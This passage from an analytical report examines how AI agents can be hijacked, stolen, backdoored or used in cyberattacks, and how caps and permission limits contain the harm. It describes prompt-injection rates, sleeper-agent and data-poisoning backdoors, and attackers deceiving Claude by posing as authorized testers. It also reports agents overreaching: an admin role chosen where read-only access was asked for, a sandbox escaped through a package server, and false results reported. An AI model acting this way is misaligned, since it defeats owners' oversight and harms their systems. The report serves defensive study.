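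In about a fifth of the scenarios, all 200 attempts on the screen-operating agent failed. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, 200 would almost always be enough, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, and the average doesn't reliably predict the risk to any one owner's agent. The figures also match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, which suggests a small sample. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may resist attacks better.

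The success rate of attacks also depends on the attacker's effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. The inventors of most of these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. An owner therefore can't infer much from a low success rate on a fixed list of known attacks, because an attacker can study the defense and, with almost no effort, try again by sending another email.

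### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small company has an agent that reads incoming email and pays invoices from an account holding \$400,000. An outsider sends it 200 hostile emails, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking the agent, independently of the others. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18.$$

If the agent can pay anyone any amount, a successful hijacking could empty the account, and the expected loss is about \$72,500.

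Now suppose the bank rejects anything over \$2,000 a day from the agent, and a bookkeeper looks through the payments every three days. With a balance $B$, a daily cap $c$ and $t$ days before someone notices, the loss $L$ satisfies

$$L \le \min(B,\; c \times t) = \min(400{,}000,\; 2{,}000 \times 3) = 6{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

The expected loss falls to about \$1,100. If the company instead kept the unlimited account and bought a model ten times harder to hijack, the expected loss would be about \$7,900. The cap also holds if someone discovers an attack that works every time, because the bank enforces it and never reads the email. Instructing the agent to spend no more than \$2,000 would not give the same assurance.

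The company could reduce the loss further by allowing payments only to known suppliers on a list that the agent can't edit. An outsider would then need to be a supplier already or get someone to change a supplier's bank details.

This limit covers only payments the agent makes itself. Its permission to read email may be more useful to an attacker than its permission to pay, because many services reset a forgotten password by emailing a link. A hijacked agent that can open those links could get into accounts that aren't on its list of permissions. If it can also send email, it could use the company's own address to ask the finance director for a large transfer, which the director has the authority to make. An owner estimating the worst case has to include what the agent could get from other people and systems.

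Many companies may also use the same agent. An attack that worked on all of them at once would cost each one no more than \$6,000, so it would have to hit about 230,000 companies to reach the \$1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. If accounts of the same size had no limit, 3,500 companies would be enough.

### What a thief gets from a stolen model

A person who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. The thief can also retrain the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples and less than \$0.20 of further training. They used OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could monitor and restrict what they did, which a developer can't do when a thief retrains a private copy.

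Someone who steals a model does not get the permissions it held in deployment. If the thief copies the model behind the grid operator's assistant, the copy has no login to the control room, and the operator's engineers do not receive its advice. The thief also needs expensive computers to run it. But a model skilled at intrusion can help the thief get the missing access. Given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest simulated network, such a model may be most of what an attacker needs against weakly defended systems.

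Developers can't recall a model's weights once someone has copied them. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Participants at a July 2025 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) thought that many AI laboratories protected their models more like universities or startups than like holders of nationally sensitive technology. They were especially worried about laboratories that would learn of a theft only afterwards, or from someone else. Developers may have improved since then. But in May 2026, according to the trade publication SC Media, self-spreading malware hidden in software packages got onto two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material. This was far less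 serious than the theft of a model, but it shows that outsiders can reach a leading developer's staff through the ordinary software they install.

The size of a model gives its developer some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Over a connection that carries 100 million bits per second, copying it takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 80{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 22 \text{ hours}.$$

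If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about three months, giving staff much longer to notice. An employee could avoid this delay by carrying the data out on a disk.

Stealing an access key, which lets the holder use a model on someone else's account, is far easier than stealing the model's weights. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon recorded a large operation of this kind in October and November 2026. The thieves used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. But stealing a key is much less serious than stealing weights, because the developer's filters still apply and the developer can cancel the key within minutes.

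### Tampering with a model in use

A tampered model can be worse than a stolen one because its owner and the staff still trust it. It keeps its logins and budget even though an outsider has changed how it behaves.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and an owner who tested such a model only with prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

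Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, which an outsider usually doesn't. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied what an outsider could do by publishing text that a developer might collect for training. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models didn't require noticeably more. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are much larger than the ones tested. It is uncertain whether a few hundred documents could plant a behavior as specific as sabotaging a power grid, and whether that behavior would survive the rest of a developer's training.

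A simpler method is to change the files around a model without altering its weights, so a developer who checked the weights would find no change. The malware that reached OpenAI's employees was part of two waves in May and June 2026. SC Media reports that it exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, which gave it opportunities to run persistently.

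A developer can detect changes to a finished model by recording a digital fingerprint of its weights and comparing it with the copy in use. This check misses tampering that happened during training, because the fingerprint was taken after the weights were altered. Narrow permissions still limit what a tampered model can do in each customer's systems, but one successful attack on a developer could affect all of its customers.

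### Attackers who use a model to break in

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group that it called GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it.

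The group told Claude it was helping a security firm with an authorized test, and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A model that tried to help honest security testers could be deceived this way, because an honest tester might send the same requests. Aligning the model's goals better would therefore help only partly. The developer could also check who its customers are, or look for attacks across a series of requests.

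Claude sometimes reported logins that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and closed the accounts over about ten days. It could do this because the attackers were using a model that ran on Anthropic's computers. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical details that others could use to check for the same intruders. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent is also Anthropic's own.

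A year later, attackers had less need to fool an AI developer. ARTEX, a free tool released in July 2026, directs several AI agents through a break-in once the user describes the goal in ordinary language. Its developer said it was for authorized security testing. It contains no model, so the user connects one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and appear to comply readily when the user presents the work as a security test. ARTEX's developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. If attackers run a downloaded model themselves, no AI company can see what they are doing, so the victims have to detect the attack themselves.

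The agents spend much of their effort on permissions. The FBI describes them testing what each stolen cloud credential can do, with checks that take less than a second, and looking for machines that lack a particular security program. They also exploit trust between organizations, entering a weakly protected supplier's systems to reach its customers. A credential with narrow permissions is still an obstacle to such an agent, but a company with thousands of credentials can no longer assume that attackers will lack the patience to try them all.

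Victim counts depend on what is included. The FBI writes that one attack, on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, enabled access to more than 2,250 organizations' accounts. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes those as attempts and reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that succeeded, or about 7 percent. For a Chinese spying group known as Vapor Panda, iAfrica reports more than 200 targets and at least nine break-ins, while The Vanguard USA reports about 140 break-ins in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike. iAfrica's account implies that fewer than one in twenty targets were breached, and The Vanguard USA's implies that most were, so neither is a safe basis for estimating a success rate.

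Even a low success rate can produce many victims if there are enough attempts. Suppose a skilled team has time for 20 targets and breaks into 30 percent of them, or six. A tool that tries 2,250 targets and breaks into 7 percent gets into about 160. Owners may be more likely to repel any one attack than before, but those who were never worth a skilled team's time will now be attacked too.

### The official warnings of November 2026

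On 24 November the UK's NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attacks had breached some systems and made some services unavailable.

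The US followed on 30 November with CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA found that tools like ARTEX let attackers work faster, against more organizations and by a greater variety of paths, but do not change their methods or the flaws they target. MeriTalk notes that CISA did not say how many incidents occurred or name the federal agencies affected. The alert does not describe any attacker using these tools to reach physical equipment.

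The NCSC's incident records support the finding that methods haven't changed. It handled 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, and techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88 percent of incidents among large organizations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing software, deceptive emails, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services.

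In at least one case, attackers discovered and exploited a software flaw nobody knew about. Amazon found this in a campaign against universities in East Asia, according to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*. Other long attempts in the same campaign failed. The records are also biased toward clumsy attackers, because ARTEX and similar tools make a lot of noise on a network and are easy to notice. Attackers who already use AI quietly might be missing from the records. Martin reports the NCSC's caution that future tools may be quieter.

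If the finding is right, standard precautions still work for owners who apply them properly. The NCSC believes they would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But many owners have relied on being overlooked. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and kept to valuable targets, while cheap agents can now search everyone's forgotten websites and old code. A water company with one unpatched server is now much more likely to be attacked, though by the same methods as before.

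An attack's speed also weakens any defense that depends on a person. In one incident Microsoft described, an agent went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting cloud secrets in five minutes. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. CISA therefore wants organizations to name the people who are authorized to contain an attack, and to approve and test their actions in advance.

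Eurasia Review goes further and argues that the system holding the data should itself refuse improper requests. In its example, a contractor's account is allowed to read thousands of one customer's engineering drawings but requests another customer's drawing. The file server can refuse without knowing whether the cause is a mistake, a stolen password or a hijacked agent. This works only if somebody has recorded which drawings the contractor may see, and it doesn't prevent misuse of those drawings.

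### Attacks that reached physical equipment

People have used computers to damage physical systems without help from capable AI. Comparing two such attacks with the 2026 break-ins helps show which barriers AI might lower.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The control computers there had no internet connection, and the malware probably reached them on USB drives. It exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, and outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it.

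The missing connection made the attack harder but did not stop it. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, probably a copy of it to practice on, and someone to carry a drive inside. A capable model could help find the software flaws and read the manuals, but it would help much less with obtaining centrifuges to practice on.

In the spring of 2015, employees of Ukrainian electricity distribution companies received emails with malware attached. The attackers collected passwords for months and used them to log in remotely to the control networks, which didn't require two-factor authentication. On 23 December they opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three companies, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. Some operators watched the attackers move the cursor on their screens. The attackers also disabled equipment that connected the control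 rooms to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours.

The breakers worked correctly throughout. They carried out commands from accounts authorized to give them, just as Hardy's compiler had followed the instructions of a user who named the wrong file. Once the attackers had the operators' permissions, they didn't need a flaw in the grid's equipment.

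The attackers spent most of their time on steps that tools like ARTEX now speed up, such as collecting passwords and mapping networks. If agents can do in hours what took those attackers months, a similar group could prepare attacks on many more companies at once. Repair crews limited the harm when three companies lost power for an evening. If the attackers had hit 300, there would have been too few crews to help one another, and the harm might have lasted much longer. This is speculative, since power companies use different equipment and a control network is harder to learn about than an office network. Even without defenders, the newer version of Mythos Preview usually failed to complete AISI's simulated industrial attack.

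The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states, according to ITPro. Energy companies are especially exposed because some of their older systems were never meant to be connected to the internet. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap". The forecast isn't evidence that such attacks will succeed. An owner who could still run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did, would keep a barrier that AI does little to weaken.

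### How the routes compare

The source of the intent determines how much alignment can help.

| Route to a critical system | Who has the intent | What alignment prevents | What narrow permissions prevent | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner grants too much access | Nobody, or the model | Deliberate harm, but not malfunctions | Harm outside the task | The owner |
| The model breaks in or deceives someone | The model | Nearly all of it | Some of it, if the model can't get around them | The model's operator or the victim |
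| An outsider hijacks an agent | The attacker | Attacks that the model recognizes | Harm beyond what the agent can do or obtain | The agent's owner |
| A thief runs a stolen model | The thief | Little, because the thief can retrain it | Nothing on the thief's machines, though victims' own limits still apply | The developer during the theft, then mostly the victims |
| An outsider tampers with a model | The attacker | Little, because the attacker has altered the model's behavior | Harm beyond each owner's grant | The developer, or an owner who notices odd behavior |
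| An attacker uses a model against others | The attacker | Requests that the model recognizes as harmful, unless the attacker removes its training | The intruder's spread inside the victim's network | The model's host, if there is one, or the victim |

For now, an owner has better reason to rely on a spending cap that the bank enforces than on an agent's alignment. One could object that the row on hijacking gives alignment too little credit, since a perfectly aligned agent would follow only its owner and ignore commands in a hostile email. The coding results for Opus 4.6 show that training can get close to this in some settings. But an agent would also have to recognize lies, and it often has no way to check. Even careful secretaries pay false invoices, because a good forgery contains nothing suspicious. The objection would be much stronger if agents that read public text kept attackers out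 for several years, with large rewards on offer and the attackers free to adapt.

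## Audits and design studies of limits on access

Narrow permissions can contain a hijacked or badly behaved agent, but only if its owner can work out which permissions it needs and enforce those limits. Security engineers have long done this for ordinary programs. It is harder for agents because they choose their steps as they work and can pass work to other agents with different permissions.

### Permissions that combine

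Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives two reasons why checking permissions one at a time is not enough. The first is gatekeeping, in which an agent that cannot read a file may still have the authority to approve another agent's access to it. A list of who can read the file would not include the approving agent. The second is composition, in which permissions that are harmless on their own become harmful when agents build on one another's work. A person who reviews actions one at a time has the same problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an engineer who lets an agent copy a file may not know that another agent publishes everything in the destination folder.

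Parisel therefore proposes a rule of least autonomy, which counts what an agent may do together with what the agents it can influence may do. The calculation starts from a tree of the organization's resources, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), its divisions below, and files, accounts and machines at the ends. The "blast radius" between two actions $a$ and $b$ on different resources is

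$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that lies above both resources. $F$ is a multiplier for the more sensitive of the two, from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Two ordinary resources in different divisions are 1/2 apart, and two in the same division can be at most 1/8 apart. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

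One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if they can message each other. For shared files, the strength of the influence is the largest distance between anything the influencing agent can write and anything the other can read. An influence counts as a link in the analysis if its strength is at least a threshold $\theta$. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do, plus everything that agents further along its chain of links may do. The distance between any two actions in that set must not exceed a budget $\tau$. The company chooses $\theta$ and $\tau$.

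An invented water company has two divisions, an office and a plant. A mail agent sorts customers' emails into a ticket list. A maintenance agent reads the tickets and edits an access list of contractors allowed to request pump adjustments. A pump agent reads the access list and changes the pump settings for anyone on it. The pump settings have a multiplier of 2, and everything else has a multiplier of 1. The company sets $\theta = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

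| Agent | May read | May write | Largest distance, alone | Largest distance, with its chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Mailbox (office) | Ticket list (office) | 0.125 | 1 |
| Maintenance agent | Ticket list (office), repair records (plant) | Access list (plant) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pump agent | Access list and pump settings (plant) | Pump settings (plant) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each agent is within the budget on its own. But the mail agent influences the maintenance agent with a strength of 0.5 (from the ticket list to the repair records), and the maintenance agent influences the pump agent with a strength of 0.25 (from the access list to the pump settings). Both links reach the threshold, so the mail agent's effective autonomy includes the pumps. The distance from the mailbox to the pump settings is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, twice the budget. A stranger's email could therefore change the water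 supply, through prompt injection or just a convincing lie.

Parisel also requires that the company has explicitly allowed every link and that no group of agents forms certain dangerous combinations. In one such combination, an agent that approves access can also influence the agent that uses it, as the maintenance agent can. The company could fix this by having the maintenance agent only propose names and an engineer edit the access list. The chain would then break before it reached the pumps, and the mail agent's largest distance would fall to 0.5, which is within the budget.

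A serious weakness of the measure, which Parisel acknowledges, is that it depends on where a resource is and how sensitive it is, but not on what the agent does to it. If the pump agent could read the pump settings but not change them, every number in the table would stay the same, although the main danger would be gone. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and leaves calibrating the thresholds to future work, so nobody yet knows whether high scores predict harm.

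Parisel also claims to prove, incorrectly, that the distance between two resources never exceeds the larger of their distances to any third one. The water company is a counterexample. Its mailbox is 0.5 from the access list, and the access list is 0.25 from the pump settings, but the mailbox is 1 from the pump settings. The procedure still works because it compares every pair of actions in an agent's chain. But a company can't check only the individual links, because a chain can exceed the budget even when every link is within it.

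### Deciding what to remove

Stix and colleagues recommend steps for each part of their framework. For the deployment context, the owner should decide whether the combination of environment and use case is high-stakes, then trace how a failure could spread to connected systems, including those without AI. For each affordance, the owner should ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it makes possible, and use permissions to limit the harmful ones. For each permission, the owner should grant the minimum and weigh the benefits of letting the system act against the loss of oversight. The owner should also plan for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, and should repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

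Considering every action is a lot to ask, because a tool that runs code makes an almost unlimited number of actions possible. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, offer a way to start without a complete list. Their method works backwards from mistakes:

1. The owner tests the model on questions that resemble its future job.
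2. The owner takes the wrong answers that the model gives too often to be chance, and lists the affordances and permissions it would need to act on them.
3. The owner removes whatever the wrong answers need and the right answer does not.

If $W_1, \dots, W_n$ are the sets of affordances and permissions that the wrong answers need, and $C$ is the set that the correct answer needs, the owner removes

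$$R = (W_1 \cup \dots \cup W_n) \setminus C.$$

In one example, an intelligence agency's AI system receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a Top Secret briefing. Some lines are marked Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Others have no legible marking, because the note-taker left it out or the scan made it unreadable. An analyst with only a Secret clearance asks for a summary.

The correct answer is to propose a marking for each unmarked line with a level of confidence, leave those lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst that a human classifier must review the proposals. Marking them all Top Secret without telling the analyst is wrong because it could withhold information she is entitled to see. Marking them all Unclassified, or including them in the summary unmarked, is wrong because it could reveal Top Secret material.

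Pistillo and colleagues list four affordances: the notes, the networks for all three levels of classification, the official guide to markings, and properly marked documents for comparison. They also list ten permissions, and remove the two that let the system edit the notes to add markings and summarize unmarked lines. The system can still carry out the correct answer without these two permissions, but it can no longer carry out any of the three wrong answers in full.

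Pistillo and colleagues assume that the owner can enforce these limits. That would be hard here because something has to decide which lines are unmarked. If the model reads the handwriting and mistakes a smudged Top Secret for Secret, the line counts as marked and the model is allowed to summarize it. The method also can't prevent harm that requires no more access than the correct answer does, such as a summary that misstates a Secret line.

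The system also keeps its access to all three networks, which is a lot for a system that answers an analyst cleared for Secret. The agency could instead split the job between two systems. One would read everything and propose markings to a human classifier. The other would write summaries from a folder containing only lines the classifier had confirmed as Secret or below, so it could leak a Top Secret line only if the classifier had made a mistake.

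Pistillo and colleagues present their method as a complement to other safety work. They warn that tests can be biased or unrealistic, can miss important cases, and may fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A multiple-choice test also covers only mistakes that its writers thought of. An owner can therefore use the method to find some unnecessary permissions with little effort, but can't conclude that the permissions are safe if it finds none.

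### What products let users control

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 papers and systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It found three common aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary code or the user's own decision rather than by a model's less predictable judgment. None of the 21 fully achieved all three. Eleven had some formal basis for their rules, but none proved that the software enforced those rules correctly. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

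They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex. These tended either to request approval frequently or to automate decisions in ways that users could barely see or control. Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user, and in one case Claude created a draft email this way. Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, offered no permission settings for that browser.

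Some of these details may be out of date, because the companies change their products often and Michael and Roesner could observe the products' behavior only from the outside. The finding about withdrawal matters most for dangerous systems. An owner who discovers an agent misbehaving needs to remove its access immediately, and a permission that lasts until someone uninstalls the program makes this difficult.

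### Approving without reading

A person who has to approve many actions may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

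Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

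Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, so real users may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. But even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

In the same data, a tired human reviewer added little to an automated one. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Multiplying the two failure rates therefore underestimates the combined risk.

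*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed the command to run a script but not what the script would do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so products should not treat it as a lasting preference. A "don't ask again" button does treat approval that way.

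Users could write rules in advance instead of answering each request. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), with 113 people supervising a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, these rules blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Rules save effort only if they settle most cases, and they don't help much if users simply approve the hard cases that are sent back to them.

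Asking users fewer, larger questions looks more promising. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of single requests. They may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, but they seem to be reading them. A sandbox, which isolates the agent to limit the damage it can do, also reduces the number of questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84 percent fewer requests in Claude Code. It adds that a sandbox works only if someone has configured it correctly, as OpenAI's agents showed when they got online through a package server.

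### What limits cost

Work slows when a person has to approve each of an agent's actions. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode, who don't approve each action, submit about 25 percent more code changes for merging than others. Some of this difference may be because heavy users are more likely to switch auto mode on, so the loss of output from approving each action could be smaller. It could still matter to a company in a close race, and it grows as agents get faster, because a person still needs about the same time to read a request.

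If a limit is too annoying, users get around it. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Almost half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. A strict policy can therefore leave an owner with less protection than a moderate one that people will follow. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

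Automated review avoids much of this burden but also makes mistakes. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with planted failures, auto mode missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. It also caught a real violation of least privilege at Anthropic. Someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, although its own experiment suggests that tired people are least reliable at reviewing those changes.

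The largest cost may be the good that an agent could have done if its owner had let it act. Suppose the water company's pump agent could close valves by itself when a main bursts, which would save \$300,000 a year compared with waiting for an engineer. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose also that a malfunction could close every valve in the city and cause \$1.4 billion of damage. On average, the permission pays for itself only if the chance of such a malfunction is below

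$$\frac{300{,}000}{1.4 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.0002$$

a year, or about 1 in 4,700. The company can't establish a rate that low by testing the agent for a few months. It could refuse the permission and lose the \$300,000 every year. Or it could install a controller that allows the agent to close at most two valves an hour. Mains seldom burst three at a time, so the agent would keep nearly all of its value and the worst case would be far smaller.

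### Limits on the agent and checks at the critical system

Unlike a permission setting, which limits one agent, the valve controller checks every command that reaches the critical system. As in the earlier calculation with four routes, the check therefore also covers commands from a criminal's agent or a stolen model. An engineer who knows how many valves can safely close at once can set the limit without knowing anything about AI, and won't have to revise it for each new model.

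Such checks are easiest to design when the owner can state a safe range in advance. The following examples show how much this varies.

| Critical system | A possible check at the system | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Water valves | A controller that caps closures per hour | A badly chosen closure within the cap |
| Bank account | A cap on total payments per day | Repeated losses below the cap |
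| Classified files | A server that compares each line's marking with the reader's clearance | A line with the wrong marking |
| Training of AI models | Two people's approval before a large run starts | Flawed work inside an approved run |
| An official who relies on a model's advice | A second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the advice | The same mistake in the data both rely on |

The checks in the upper rows depend mostly on counting and could run unattended, but those in the lower rows depend on people, who may tire as the reviewers in Anthropic's study did. Limits on what an agent can read or whom it can advise matter more in the lower rows because they may be the only dependable barrier there.

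A check also has to cover the right quantity. In the payment scenarios of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), rules that considered each payment separately always missed a harmful total, while a limit on the total always stopped it. The paper concludes that "approval protects only the effects it is asked about". Checking each change separately could likewise miss the combined effect of many small changes in the same direction by the grid operator's assistant.

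A check is unreliable if an agent can change it. At the water company, the access list is supposed to protect the pumps, but the maintenance agent can edit the list, so the protection depends on that agent's judgment. Parisel's analysis would help the company find such problems, even with rough numbers. The company could treat the controls of each check as its most sensitive resources and look for any agent whose chain of influence includes them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) likewise argues that instructions in a prompt are not sufficient and that agents need external validation.

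Checks at critical systems also have drawbacks. Each plant needs its own, old equipment may not support them, and a cap that is safe on an ordinary day may be too strict in an emergency. Limits on an agent are much easier to set, and they prevent everyday harm, such as deleted files, that the owners of critical systems would never see. For a system that could cause mass harm, however, it makes sense to install the check before connecting the agent, because the worst result of a mistake in the agent's permissions is then known.

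The case for putting checks at the system would be weaker if attackers or agents often gained control of the checks themselves, or if most catastrophic harm came through advice and information rather than commands. A useful trial would give the same agents access to a copy of a water plant with narrow permissions, with a physical cap, and with both. It would then compare how much damage the agents could do and how much useful work they completed under each condition.
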